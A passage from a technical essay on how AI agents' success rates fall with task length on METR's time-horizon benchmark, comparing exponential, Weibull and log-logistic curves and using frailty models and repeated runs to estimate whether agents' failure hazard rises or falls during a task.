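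Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with a different way of dividing the families and twelve versions of the score. The shared slope did better than separate slopes on eleven. Their own curve, which bends to follow the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, did better than the shared-slope log-logistic on all twelve, though not always by more than the margin of error. The improvement came from using the same bend for all models. METR had tried flexible curves without success, but it had fitted a separate one to each model.

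Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, while for the strongest models the curves almost coincide. An exponential, a Weibull and an ordinary log-logistic all fail to fit the flat stretch, because each falls smoothly at every length. The stretch appears in the results of many models, so it probably has more to do with METR's tasks than with how any agent fails. The stretch should also lower κ for models whose horizons lie near it, since their success rates barely fall over a fifteenfold increase in length.

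For most purposes, the choice among these curves matters less than the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable curves METR tried, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of 2. METR considers the mix of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction for the 50% horizon. Excluding the few public tasks reduced the same model's 50% horizon by 40%.

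### The missing score for the exponential

No one seems to have published a held-out score for the plain exponential on METR's data, so the formal comparison Ord called for in 2025 is still incomplete. METR's list of alternatives includes the Weibull but not the exponential, and Nguyen and Fithian's four main models include neither. Zhao cites an October 2026 preprint by Mahendrakar that discusses the constant-hazard account and two rivals. The citation is for the preprint's argument that all three describe different levels of the same data, not for a test of fit.

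In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord argued for the exponential partly because it is simple. Fitting the 20 models in METR's comparison takes 20 parameters with the exponential, 40 with the ordinary log-logistic, and 21 with a log-logistic whose slope is shared across models. The shared-slope version is almost as simple as the exponential, and it has done better on unseen tasks than the ordinary log-logistic, which is the version Ord argued against.

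The exponential would probably do badly on the log score, because it predicts extreme probabilities for very short and very long tasks. Given the original GPT-4's half-life of 3.5 minutes, the exponential puts the chance of completing a one-hour task at about 1 in 140,000, while a log-logistic with a slope of 0.83 puts it at about 1 in 12. A single success on such a task would greatly worsen the exponential's score. For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, the exponential predicts only about one failure in 12,500 attempts at a five-second task, but METR notes that models do occasionally fail very easy tasks. Squared error is less sensitive to rare events, so the exponential might come closer to the other curves on that measure.

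The fairest comparison with the exponential would be a Weibull with one κ shared by all models. It would show how much, if at all, lowering κ from 1 to about 0.6 improves predictions for unseen tasks. Until someone does this, the evidence against the exponential is Hamilton's estimates of κ and slopes that are consistently too flat for an exponential.

### Beyond software

All of these fits use METR's own task suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the same kind of curve to nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming, video understanding and the use of websites and desktop programs, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The study did not compare the log-logistic with the exponential or the Weibull, but it did test whether success falls clearly with task length, as all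 three curves require.

METR could estimate the slope of success against task length where it had results for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard ones. The relationship was strongest on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where the slope was much steeper than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the harder problems there are both longer and harder in other ways. On both METR's own tasks and mathematics problems in the style of the American AIME contest, weak models had about the same slope as strong ones.

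For other benchmarks METR had only an overall percentage, and a single percentage can't determine both a horizon and a slope. METR assumed its own suite's average slope, a β of about 0.87, and solved for the horizon. (METR gives this slope as 0.6 because it measures it per doubling of length.) The horizons it obtained this way for agents using websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. These horizons can't count as evidence that the curve fits, because METR assumed the curve's shape to calculate them. METR didn't need to fit a slope for self-driving, where mean time between failures is already a standard measure. A car that drives for longer mostly does more of the same thing, so a constant hazard is a more natural assumption for driving than for a coding project.

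On video benchmarks, video length hardly predicted success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on Video-MME videos under two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video. On LongVideoBench, agents usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

METR checked whether long irrelevant passages in the videos were hiding an effect of length on success. It ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of the video a viewer needs to see to answer each question. The success rate fell by less than one percentage point with each doubling of the relevant length, a result also consistent with no effect.

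These results are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because a video's length doesn't measure how long a person needs to answer a question about it. Someone can skip through an hour of footage and find the answer in a few minutes. METR's explanation is that questions about long videos don't require more steps than questions about short ones, so a model doesn't have more chances to fail. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, has a similar limitation. OpenAI's o1 did no worse on the more expensive jobs, but a job's price is only loosely related to the time it takes.

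GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is a better test because METR used human answering times. These times predicted success well for the older GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got most questions right. When a model knows nearly everything on a test, its remaining errors may come from mislabelled answers or odd gaps in its knowledge, which need not be more common in questions that take people longer. The set is also small and covers a narrow range of times, so METR treats the pattern as noisy.

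The broadest evidence is on ordinary office work and comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), which fits logistic curves to success by task duration, using thousands of workers' ratings of AI output on tasks from across the labour market. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the paper found that human time poorly predicted whether the AI succeeded. Errors in the reported durations could explain some of this, since they flatten the fitted slope, as they do in METR's data. If the weak relationship is real, an AI system's 50% horizon for office work would be a poor guide to which jobs it can do, and a manager would learn more from the kind of task than from the hours it takes.

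## How mixed task difficulty can look like a falling failure rate

Hamilton concluded from a κ fitted across many tasks that models "get better over time" as they work on each one, and Ord agreed. Hamilton warned that METR's data can't separate a task's length from its difficulty, which is why he wrote "task time/difficulty". But if tasks that take humans the same time differ in how hard they are for an agent, the hazard calculated from the curve can also fall even though the agent's failure rate doesn't fall during any individual task.

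### Half the tasks hard, half easy

Suppose half of an agent's tasks at every length are hard and half are easy. The agent's half-life is 30 minutes on the hard tasks and 8 hours on the easy ones, so its hazard is constant within each task, at 1.39 per hour on hard tasks and 0.09 per hour on easy ones.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
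| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 8 hours | under 0.01% | 50% | 25% |

Treating the last column alone as a survival curve gives an average hazard of 0.40 per hour over the first two hours and 0.12 over the next two, so the agent's failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. A Weibull curve through the overall rates at one hour and four hours has a κ of about 0.47, which is lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading models.

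The overall hazard falls because most of the early failures are on hard tasks, which the agent almost never completes at longer lengths. At two hours, 93% of the agent's successes are on easy tasks, so beyond that length the overall success curve falls at nearly the same rate as the curve for easy tasks. At longer lengths, the hazard levels off at 0.09 per hour.

For a user who can't tell the two kinds of task apart, the falling hazard is still useful for prediction. An agent that has worked for two hours on a four-hour task without failing is probably on an easy one, and its chance of getting through the remaining two hours is 79%, compared with 45% for the first two. But the agent hasn't become more reliable, because on an easy task its chance of getting through the first two hours is the same as its chance of getting through the last two once it gets there.

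The cause of the falling hazard also affects what developers should do. Hamilton suggested that the way to build better agents may be to train models to reduce their hazard over time. If the hazard falls because of a mix of easy and hard tasks, a low κ doesn't show that a model can do this, and making the agent better at the hard tasks could raise κ towards 1.

### Frailty, from human mortality to AI tasks

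Demographers had already studied this problem in human mortality. Standard life tables treat people of the same age as having the same risk of dying. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables in which each person has a frailty, a fixed number that multiplies a standard death rate at every age. Frail people tend to die earlier, so the survivors become more robust on average as a cohort gets older. The cohort's death rate therefore rises more slowly than any individual member's, and standard methods underestimate how fast individuals age.

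In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) collected cases in which a population's pattern is misleading about its members. For example, released prisoners reoffend at a rate that declines with time since release. Gradual reform could explain this, but Vaupel and Yashin reproduced the decline with two groups that never change. If 60% of the prisoners have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the other 40% have one of 0.01, the overall rate starts at 0.04 and falls towards 0.01. Similarly, if half of a batch of machines are defective and break down at a high constant rate, the batch's failure rate falls at first, even while every sound machine is wearing out. Vaupel and Yashin warned that mistaking the population's pattern for that of individuals can lead to bad policy, because the effect of an intervention usually depends on how individuals behave.

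For AI agents, frailty is a property of the task and measures how many times higher the agent's hazard is on that task than on a standard one. Tasks don't drop out of METR's suite the way frail people drop out of a cohort, and METR averages over the tasks at each length. The average still follows the same formula as long as the mix of frailties is the same at every length.

One kind of mix leads straight to METR's own formula. Suppose that each task has a constant hazard λ, and that these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, so that low hazards are common and very high ones are rare. The agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt). Averaged over all the tasks, its success rate is

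S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · h e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

This is the log-logistic curve with a slope β of 1. Vaupel and Yashin's *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations* gives a general version for human mortality, which reduces to this one when the variance of frailty is 1. By their figures, the observed hazard is half that of a person with average frailty at birth when half the population is still alive, and a tenth of it when a tenth is still alive.

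Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, had studied the same mathematics two years before he proposed half-lives for agents. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer still, such as books that have been in print for centuries. People often explain it by saying that such things grow more robust with age. Ord showed that it also arises when each object has a constant hazard, provided that the size of the hazard varies. If the hazards are spread evenly between zero and some maximum K, the average survival curve is

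S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

For large t this is close to 1/(Kt), so doubling the time halves the chance of survival, whereas under a single constant hazard it would square that chance. Ord notes that radioactive isotopes taken together show the Lindy effect, although no single isotope does.

A mixture's hazard can fall even when every object in it becomes more fragile over time. Ord let each object's hazard grow as a power of time, and the mixture's hazard still fell in the long run. This effect disappears if the hazards grow exponentially, as they do for people in old age. It also fades eventually if every hazard is at least some positive minimum, which is why the hazard in the example of hard and easy tasks levels off.

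Ord applied this to agents in a footnote to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* METR fits a separate curve to each model, which avoids mixing strong and weak models but still mixes easy and hard tasks. Each task could therefore have a constant hazard even if the combined results don't show one. The main text makes a similar point about mixing people of different skill. Ord's 2026 post doesn't return to this possibility, although constant hazards that differ between tasks also predict a κ below 1.

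METR's results contain a clear case of mixed difficulty. The RE-Bench tasks all have a human time of eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its runs on four of them. When METR left out RE-Bench and the other public tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, so the fitted curve puts its chance of success slightly below 50% on the remaining eight-hour tasks. METR notes that RE-Bench tasks involve optimisation, and that Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at this.

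### One curve from falling, constant and rising hazards

Zhao worked out how much a fitted curve can reveal about hazards within tasks when difficulty varies. The first result is that every log-logistic curve with β at or below 1, and every Weibull curve with κ at or below 1, could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The exponential distribution of hazards above gives the log-logistic curve with β equal to 1.

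A mix of constant hazards never has a rising hazard, so it can't produce a log-logistic curve with β above 1, whose hazard rises at first. β is at or below 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a sixth and a quarter, so their curves are consistent with a mix of constant hazards.

Zhao's own fits mostly do as well. On METR's newer suite, TH1.1, only one of 20 models has a slope above 1. On TH1.0, 15 of 32 models do, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Slopes above 1 would rule out constant hazards if the log-logistic were exactly right, but they are weak evidence here because Zhao gives no margins of error for them, and the Weibull that closely resembles GPT-5's curve is compatible with constant hazards.

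The second result allows the hazard to change during a task. In Zhao's model, the agent completes a task of length t with probability

S_i(t) = exp(−z_i · (t/s)^k)

where z_i is the frailty of task i, s is a time scale shared by all tasks, and k is the within-task shape, which works like κ but describes the hazard during a single task. The frailties can have any distribution, as long as it is the same for tasks of every length. Zhao proves that such a mix can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k is at least β, and a Weibull curve with shape κ if and only if k is at least κ.

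Very short tasks show why k can't be smaller. On a log-logistic curve with β = 1, making an already short task 100 times shorter cuts the chance of failure about 100-fold. If k were 0.5, each task's chance of failure would fall only 10-fold, because the square root of 100 is 10. Averaging over tasks can't make that drop larger, so the agent would fail very short tasks more often than the curve predicts. k has no corresponding upper limit, because a wide enough spread of difficulty can flatten any steeper decline.

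Zhao illustrates this with three ways of producing a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. A task with frailty z has a success rate of e^(−zu), where u = (t/s)^k. The table gives the average of e^(−zu) over all tasks for three spreads of frailty.

| Hazard during each task | k | u | Average over tasks | Resulting curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 13% each time elapsed time doubles | 0.8 | (t/s)^0.8 | 1/(1 + u) | 1/(1 + (t/s)^0.8) |
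| Constant | 1 | t/s | 1/(1 + u^0.8) | 1/(1 + (t/s)^0.8) |
| Doubles each time elapsed time doubles | 2 | (t/s)^2 | 1/(1 + u^0.4) | 1/(1 + (t/s)^0.8) |

In all three cases, the agent completes 75% of tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, 50% of tasks at the horizon, and 25% of tasks four times as long as the horizon. The three curves are identical at every length, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the three cases.

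The frailties follow an exponential distribution when k is 0.8, but the other two rows need a wider spread, called a Mittag-Leffler distribution, in which a few tasks are so hard that the average frailty is infinite. The infinite average is needed only to match the curve at lengths arbitrarily close to zero. A handful of groups of tasks with different constant hazards can match the curve very closely over the range that METR measures. Zhao also simulated data with a constant hazard within every task and frailties of this type, then fitted a Weibull curve as Hamilton had done and got a κ of 0.53.

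So within this model, a κ of 0.6 rules out a hazard that falls more steeply than a Weibull with shape 0.6, but not a shallower fall, a constant hazard or a steep rise. Zhao describes the proofs as short consequences of classical results and discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao then checked. The central claim is easy to check without the proofs, because substituting each u in the table into its average gives the same curve.

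### The prefix assumption

METR's curve can be read as a record of when failures happen only if a task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one. This prefix assumption would be needed even if every task of the same length were equally hard.

Suppose an agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, as on a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. Under the prefix assumption, it gets through the first hour of a four-hour task half the time. To reach 20% overall, it must get through the remaining three hours in 40% of those attempts. The average hazard therefore falls from 0.69 per hour in the first hour to 0.31 per hour in the next three.

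Without the assumption, the four-hour tasks could be easier per hour from the start. A constant hazard of 0.40 an hour also gives a 20% success rate, and the agent would get through the first hour 67% of the time. Or it might get through the first hour 95% of the time and fail mostly near the end, when it has to fit the parts together. METR's data are compatible with any first-hour success rate from 20% to 100%, because they include each task at only one length and give only its final result.

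There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. A one-hour task requires the agent to understand the instructions, do the work and submit an answer, while the first hour of a four-hour task may be mostly reading and planning, with nothing yet to submit. The kind of task in METR's suite also changes with length, from single steps to research problems, so comparing short tasks with long ones partly means comparing different kinds of work.

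The prefix assumption also affects what k means. With it, a k above 1 means that the hazard rises as the agent works, perhaps because its errors compound. Without it, Zhao explains, a k above 1 means only that the risk of failure grows faster than in proportion to human time, which could happen because longer tasks are harder in ways that their human times understate. Running the same task several times, as Ord suggested in general terms in 2023, can help separate differences between tasks from k, but it can't test the prefix assumption. Researchers have to observe the same task at several lengths to do that.

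### Errors in human times

Tasks can also look mixed in difficulty because their recorded lengths are wrong. If a task listed at one hour actually takes people three, an agent with a constant hazard faces three times the cumulative hazard that the listed length implies. Judged by recorded time alone, the task looks the same as a correctly timed one-hour task with a frailty of 3.

METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of the true value, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of about four. It based these ranges on comparisons of different people's times for the same task and of experts' estimates with later timings. In METR's error model, the geometric mean of four timings would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true value 80% of the time, compared with about three for a single timing.

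To see how such errors flatten the curve, suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a one-hour half-life. Suppose also that, of the tasks at each recorded length, a third really take a third of that time, a third take exactly that time, and a third take three times as long. The typical error is then larger than that of a single timing and smaller than that of an estimate.

| Recorded length | Success if all lengths were right | Success with the errors |
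|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 79% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 47% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 15% |

The errors lower success rates on tasks that look short, because some are actually longer, and raise them on tasks that look long, because some are actually shorter. A Weibull curve through the rates at 15 minutes and four hours has a κ of about 0.75, even though the hazard is constant. Errors of this size could therefore explain a κ in the upper part of Hamilton's range, but a κ of 0.6 would also require real differences in difficulty or hazards that do fall.

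The timing errors in METR's suite are also uneven. METR treats tasks that take a few seconds as having no timing error, while most tasks of eight hours or more have only estimated times. The blurring is therefore worst for the longest tasks, where an agent's unexpected successes make the hazard appear to fall.

Many of the longest recorded times are probably too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Success on those tasks then makes an agent look more capable than it is. The exaggeration arises if the recorded times scatter around the true ones, as timings do. If an expert instead gives the same typical estimate for a range of similar tasks, the true times scatter around the recorded one, and the longest recorded times need not be exaggerated, though the curve still flattens. To see how much overestimated lengths might matter, METR set every task longer than eight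 hours to exactly eight. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so METR concluded that gross overestimates of the longest tasks did not produce the long horizons.

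## What repeated runs of the same task reveal about the failure rate

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, but the success curve uses only the average of those runs and doesn't show how often they agree. A task's difficulty is the same in every run, so if an agent always passes some one-hour tasks and always fails others, those tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. If its results on each task vary from run to run, chance plays a larger part.

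The usual measure of agreement between runs is all-runs success, or pass^r, the probability that r separate runs of a task all succeed. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, gives each agent three attempts at each task and reports how often a single attempt passes, how often at least one of the three passes, and how often all three pass (pass^3). A single requirement can make a task hard whatever its length. In one ShellBench task, 331 of 531 attempts across all models and settings failed only because of how they named their sources.

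### Two runs of one task and one run of a longer task

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of λ per hour on some task. It completes t hours of work with probability e^(−λt), so two separate runs both succeed with probability

e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) = e^(−λ·2t)

If the hazard is constant, the chance that an agent succeeds on both of two independent runs of a t-hour task equals its chance of succeeding on one run of a task twice as long with the same hazard, because either way it has to get through 2t hours of the same risk.

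The equation holds for any λ, so it also holds on average over any mix of easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at both lengths. The agent in the earlier example has a half-life of 30 minutes on half its tasks and 8 hours on the rest. Two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 6% of the time if the task is hard and 84% if it is easy. The average is 45%, which is also the agent's single-run success rate on two-hour tasks. This match correctly indicates a constant hazard, whereas a Weibull curve fitted to the agent's single runs wrongly suggested a falling one.

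The two-run horizon is the task length at which two runs of the same task both succeed half the time. If every task has a constant hazard, the two-run horizon is exactly half the ordinary 50% horizon, regardless of how difficulty varies across tasks.

Zhao extends this to hazards that rise or fall. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of frailty z with probability exp(−z·(t/s)^k), so r runs all succeed with probability exp(−r·z·(t/s)^k). Making the task r^(1/k) times longer also multiplies the exponent by r. Averaging over tasks gives

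pass^r(t) = S(r^(1/k) · t)

On a logarithmic scale of task length, the two-run curve is therefore the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k doublings. Suppose an agent's single-run 50% horizon is 4 hours. If its two-run horizon is 2 hours, the gap is one doubling and k is 1. If its two-run horizon is 1 hour, the gap is two doublings, k is 0.5, and the hazard falls. A gap of less than one doubling means k is above 1.

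The gap can distinguish cases with the same ordinary success curve. In the table, the three agents discussed earlier share a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of 4 hours.

| Hazard during each task | k | Gap in doublings (1/k) | Chance that two runs of a 4-hour task both succeed | Two-run horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 1.25 | 33% | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 36% | 2 hours |
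| Rising | 2 | 0.5 | 43% | 2 hours 50 minutes |

Repeated runs of the same task agree more when k is larger. A larger k makes success on each individual task fall more steeply with length. If the overall curve is still just as gentle, the tasks must differ more in difficulty, so there will be more tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

However, the values for a constant hazard and for one proportional to elapsed time differ by only 7 percentage points in the fourth column, so estimating k requires many tasks as well as repeated runs.

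### How often METR's runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI model attempted a METR task several times, all its runs had the same result in 83% of cases. If the chance of success depended only on task length and the runs were independent, their baseline curves would predict about 60%. The prediction is that high because most tasks in the suite are much shorter or much longer than any given model's horizon, which makes their results fairly predictable. For a task at the horizon, six independent runs would all have the same result only 3% of the time.

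The extra agreement is strong evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for the same model. It doesn't show that the hazard rises, because a mix of constant hazards also makes runs agree. Nguyen and Fithian used the result in their statistical model, which gives less weight to an AI's results on a task with many runs, since eight runs that nearly always agree contain little more information than one. They didn't study how the hazard changes.

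*The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint by Merlet Echavarría, measured agreement between repeated runs in a way that bears on the hazard. Zhao reports that the preprint used the same METR data and fitted curves to the chance that four runs all succeed. With a constant hazard, the four-run horizon would be four times shorter than the single-run horizon, but on average across models it was only 2.33 times shorter on TH1.0 and 2.39 times on TH1.1. In Zhao's model this ratio is 4^(1/k), which gives a k of about 1.6 on both suites. Merlet Echavarría presents the ratio as a measure of how much less reliable agents are than their headline horizons suggest, and doesn't model what happens within a task.

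Princeton's findings on agent reliability, which come from other benchmarks, emphasise disagreement between runs. Agents that can solve a task often fail to repeat it, and every model shows a substantial gap between the share of tasks it solves at least once and the share it solves every time. This is compatible with METR's data. Every task with mixed results counts as a success on the first measure and a failure on the second, so the two can be far apart even when most tasks give unanimous results. But the findings suggest caution about applying an estimate of k from METR's software tasks to other kinds of work.

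### Zhao's estimates of k

Zhao used METR's two public sets of individual run results, which contain 41,629 runs on the 170 tasks of TH1.0 and 24,008 runs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. The two sets share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the second is only partly an independent check on results from the first. Zhao dropped runs that ended in fatal errors, kept tasks that a model had attempted at least twice, and analysed only models with at least 60 such tasks. This left 33 models on TH1.0 and 20 on TH1.1.

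For each task, Zhao calculated the share of pairs of runs in which both passed. If an agent passes four of six runs, for example, both runs passed in 6 of the 15 pairs, or 40%. Zhao then fitted METR's log-logistic curve to each model's ordinary success rates and slid the same curve sideways until it best matched the pair rates. The distance it moved, in doublings, is the estimate of 1/k. To find a 95% interval for each estimate, Zhao repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the task families.

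Pairs of runs can agree for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If METR starts six runs together and a server fails, all six may fail. That would make the tasks look more all-or-nothing than they are and raise k. Zhao therefore grouped runs into batches, starting a new batch whenever more than an hour passed between consecutive start times, and repeated the analysis using only pairs from different batches.

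In the analyses that Zhao treats as formal evidence, no model's interval for the gap lay entirely above one doubling. These analyses include several hundred combinations of model and method, but they reuse the same runs, so their number adds little evidence. Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence that the hazard doesn't fall. Repeated runs therefore don't support the claim that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

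Zhao counts a model as frontier if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes. On the old suite, all five frontier models had different-batch intervals entirely below one doubling, which points to a k above 1. On the new suite, only five of the ten frontier models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those five had intervals below one doubling. The table gives the estimates for two models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

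| Model and suite | 50% horizon in Zhao's fit | Gap, all pairs | Gap, different batches | k, different batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, TH1.0 | 121 minutes | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.48) | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, TH1.1 | 241 minutes | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.76) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 664 minutes | 0.53 (0.29 to 0.93) | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) | 1.8 |

GPT-5's all-pairs gap on the old suite implies a two-run horizon of about 100 minutes, while a constant hazard would imply 60 minutes. GPT-5's intervals exclude a constant hazard on both suites. The different-batch interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends just past 1, so a constant hazard remains possible for that model.

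On the old suite, GPT-5's ordinary success curve already suggested a rising hazard. Repeated runs add more information for models such as Claude Opus 4.5, whose curve on that suite was compatible with a constant hazard in every task. Claude Opus 4.5's different-batch gap was 0.43, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.79.

The result on the new suite depends heavily on how METR obtained the human times. With all pairs of runs and all tasks included, nine of the ten frontier models had intervals below one doubling. When Zhao limited the analysis to tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten did. On the old suite, the same limit reduced the count from all five models to three.

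Part of the change is a loss of precision, since fewer tasks give wider intervals. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the new suite's human times are expert values, so Zhao's restriction removes a large share of the tasks, including most of the long ones. But the estimates also changed. The median gap across all the TH1.1 models that Zhao analysed was 0.66 with all tasks and 0.78 with only the human-timed ones. Across the 13 models that could be analysed on estimated tasks alone, it was 0.98, almost exactly what a constant hazard predicts.

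Both subsets therefore have a larger median gap than the full suite. This may be because estimated tasks differ from timed ones in how hard they are for agents, and make up more of the suite as length increases. Combining the two groups could then shrink the gap even if the hazard were close to constant in each. Zhao lists this change in the kinds of task and errors in the human times as possible causes, but doesn't establish either. Until someone establishes the cause, the new suite is weak evidence for a k above 1. The old suite is better evidence because METR had estimated the times of only 21 of its tasks, but Zhao didn't separate timed from estimated tasks in the different-batch analysis.

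Zhao's paper is also a single-author preprint from November 2026, and AI assistants, mainly Claude, wrote the analysis code and much of the derivation. The shift formula is short enough to check by hand, but the estimates depend on many choices in the code, which is public. Merlet Echavarría's averages agree with the direction of these estimates but come from the same runs. Zhao's 95% intervals may also be slightly too narrow, since they contained the true value between 88% and 95% of the time in small simulations based on the designs of two models' data.

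### How the estimates could be wrong

The method attributes all agreement between runs to the task. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, explain why this is risky. The chance that r runs all succeed is at least the single-run success rate raised to the power r, and it is higher whenever the chance of success varies with something the runs share. That could be the task's difficulty, but also a prompt template or the state of a cache. They recommend investigating a large excess over this minimum before treating repeated runs as independent.

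Zhao tested for one source of dependence by checking whether two runs from the same batch have the same outcome more often than two from different batches. On a scale where 0 means no extra agreement and 1 means that runs in a batch always have the same outcome, the estimate for the new suite's frontier models was −0.11, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.07. Raising any of those models' gaps to one doubling would take a value of at least 0.26, so batch effects probably don't explain the result. On the old suite, the interval ran from −0.43 to 0.82, which is too wide to rule out batch effects. Zhao relies there on pairs from different batches, which can still be affected by conditions that all batches share.

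The two-run curve is a shifted copy of the single-run curve only if long tasks have the same mix of frailties as short ones. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and 8 hours on easy ones, and that half of one-hour tasks are hard but three-quarters of two-hour tasks are. Its single-run success rate falls from 58% at one hour to 26% at two, while the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is 45%. The single-run curve reaches 45% after about 0.4 of a doubling in task length, which would suggest a k of about 2.5, even though the hazard is constant within every task.

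An excess of easy long tasks would have the opposite effect. The RE-Bench problems are an obvious possible source of such an excess because they are easy for Claude Opus 4.6 relative to their length. But restricting the analysis to HCAST tasks didn't change the number of frontier models with all-pairs intervals below one on either suite.

The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is harder to reconcile with Zhao's model, in which a task's cumulative risk should grow 15-fold over that range if k is 1, and more if k is larger. Nguyen and Fithian also let the spread of difficulty vary with task length, while Zhao holds it fixed. When Zhao dropped tasks under 8 minutes, which removes part of the flat stretch, four of the five frontier models on the old suite and nine of the ten on the new one still had all-pairs intervals below one. The conclusion therefore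 doesn't depend on the shortest tasks, but this check doesn't show that the spread is constant among the longer ones.

In Zhao's formula the hazard changes as a power of elapsed time, but the direction of the result is the same whenever the average hazard over a task doesn't increase with the task's length. Doubling a task's length then at most doubles its cumulative risk, whereas running the task twice exactly doubles it. Two runs of a task are therefore no more likely to both succeed than one run of a task twice as long is to succeed, so the gap must be at least one doubling. A gap reliably below one doubling would mean that the average hazard rises over at least part of the range.

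Zhao's estimates still assume that the success curve is log-logistic. A more flexible curve gave intervals that all included one doubling but were too wide to be informative. Another test uses three runs, which should move the curve 1.58 times as far as two runs do. The two estimates of k differed significantly for 5 of 20 models on the new suite and 3 of 31 on the old one, whereas chance alone would produce about one in 20. Only one of those eight cases involved a frontier model, so the formula seems to fit the strongest models better than the rest.

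A task needs at least two runs to enter the analysis, and METR may not have repeated all kinds of task equally often. Zhao worked out two artificial examples in which the hazard is constant and the true gap is 1. The estimated gap is 1.14 if tasks the agent tends to fail are more likely to be included, and 1.73 if tasks it tends to pass are more likely to be included. Both errors would hide a rising hazard, though other patterns of selection could make the hazard appear to rise when it doesn't.

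Removing tasks that every model solves or that none solves also distorts the gap. In Zhao's example, removing them turns a true gap of 1 into 1.69. A benchmark that discards such tasks because they don't help rank models would be a poor source for estimating k.

The estimated gap depends on how accurate the recorded human times are. If they scatter randomly around the true times, the estimated gap is too large, and correcting for the scatter would strengthen the case for a rising hazard. Zhao made this correction using METR's own estimates of the noise, and the median gap for frontier models fell from 0.52 to 0.43 on the new suite and from 0.39 to 0.34 on the old one. The correction is too large if some of the error instead comes from true times scattering around a typical estimate.

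A systematic error could have the opposite effect. METR (2026) excludes failed human attempts from its time estimates because people often failed for unrelated reasons, but notes that treating those failures as evidence of a longer task would increase the measured lengths. Since failures were common on the longer tasks, the longest recorded times may be too short relative to the others. An agent's risk would then appear to grow faster than human time because the recorded times grow too slowly.

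ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error of that size would not explain GPT-5's gap. If tasks recorded at eight hours really took twelve, while one-hour tasks had the right times, a constant hazard would produce a gap of about 0.84. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would also shorten the longest recorded times, but says the available data can't test this. If it made the eight-hour times too short by a factor of 2.3, a figure ErnestScribbler takes from the differences between people, the gap would be about 0.71. This is still above the estimates for GPT-5 but inside the intervals for several frontier models on the new suite.

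### Rising risk or harder long tasks

Even if all these assumptions were correct, a k above 1 would have two possible explanations. Suppose k is 2 and an agent has a 90% chance of completing a certain kind of one-hour task. Doubling the length quadruples the cumulative risk, so the agent has a 66% chance of completing a two-hour task of the same kind.

The risk of failure may rise as the agent works. If so, the agent would get through the first hour of the two-hour task 90% of the time, as it does on a one-hour task, but through the second hour only 73% of the time. This pattern would appear if errors led to further errors or if the agent lost track of its earlier decisions.

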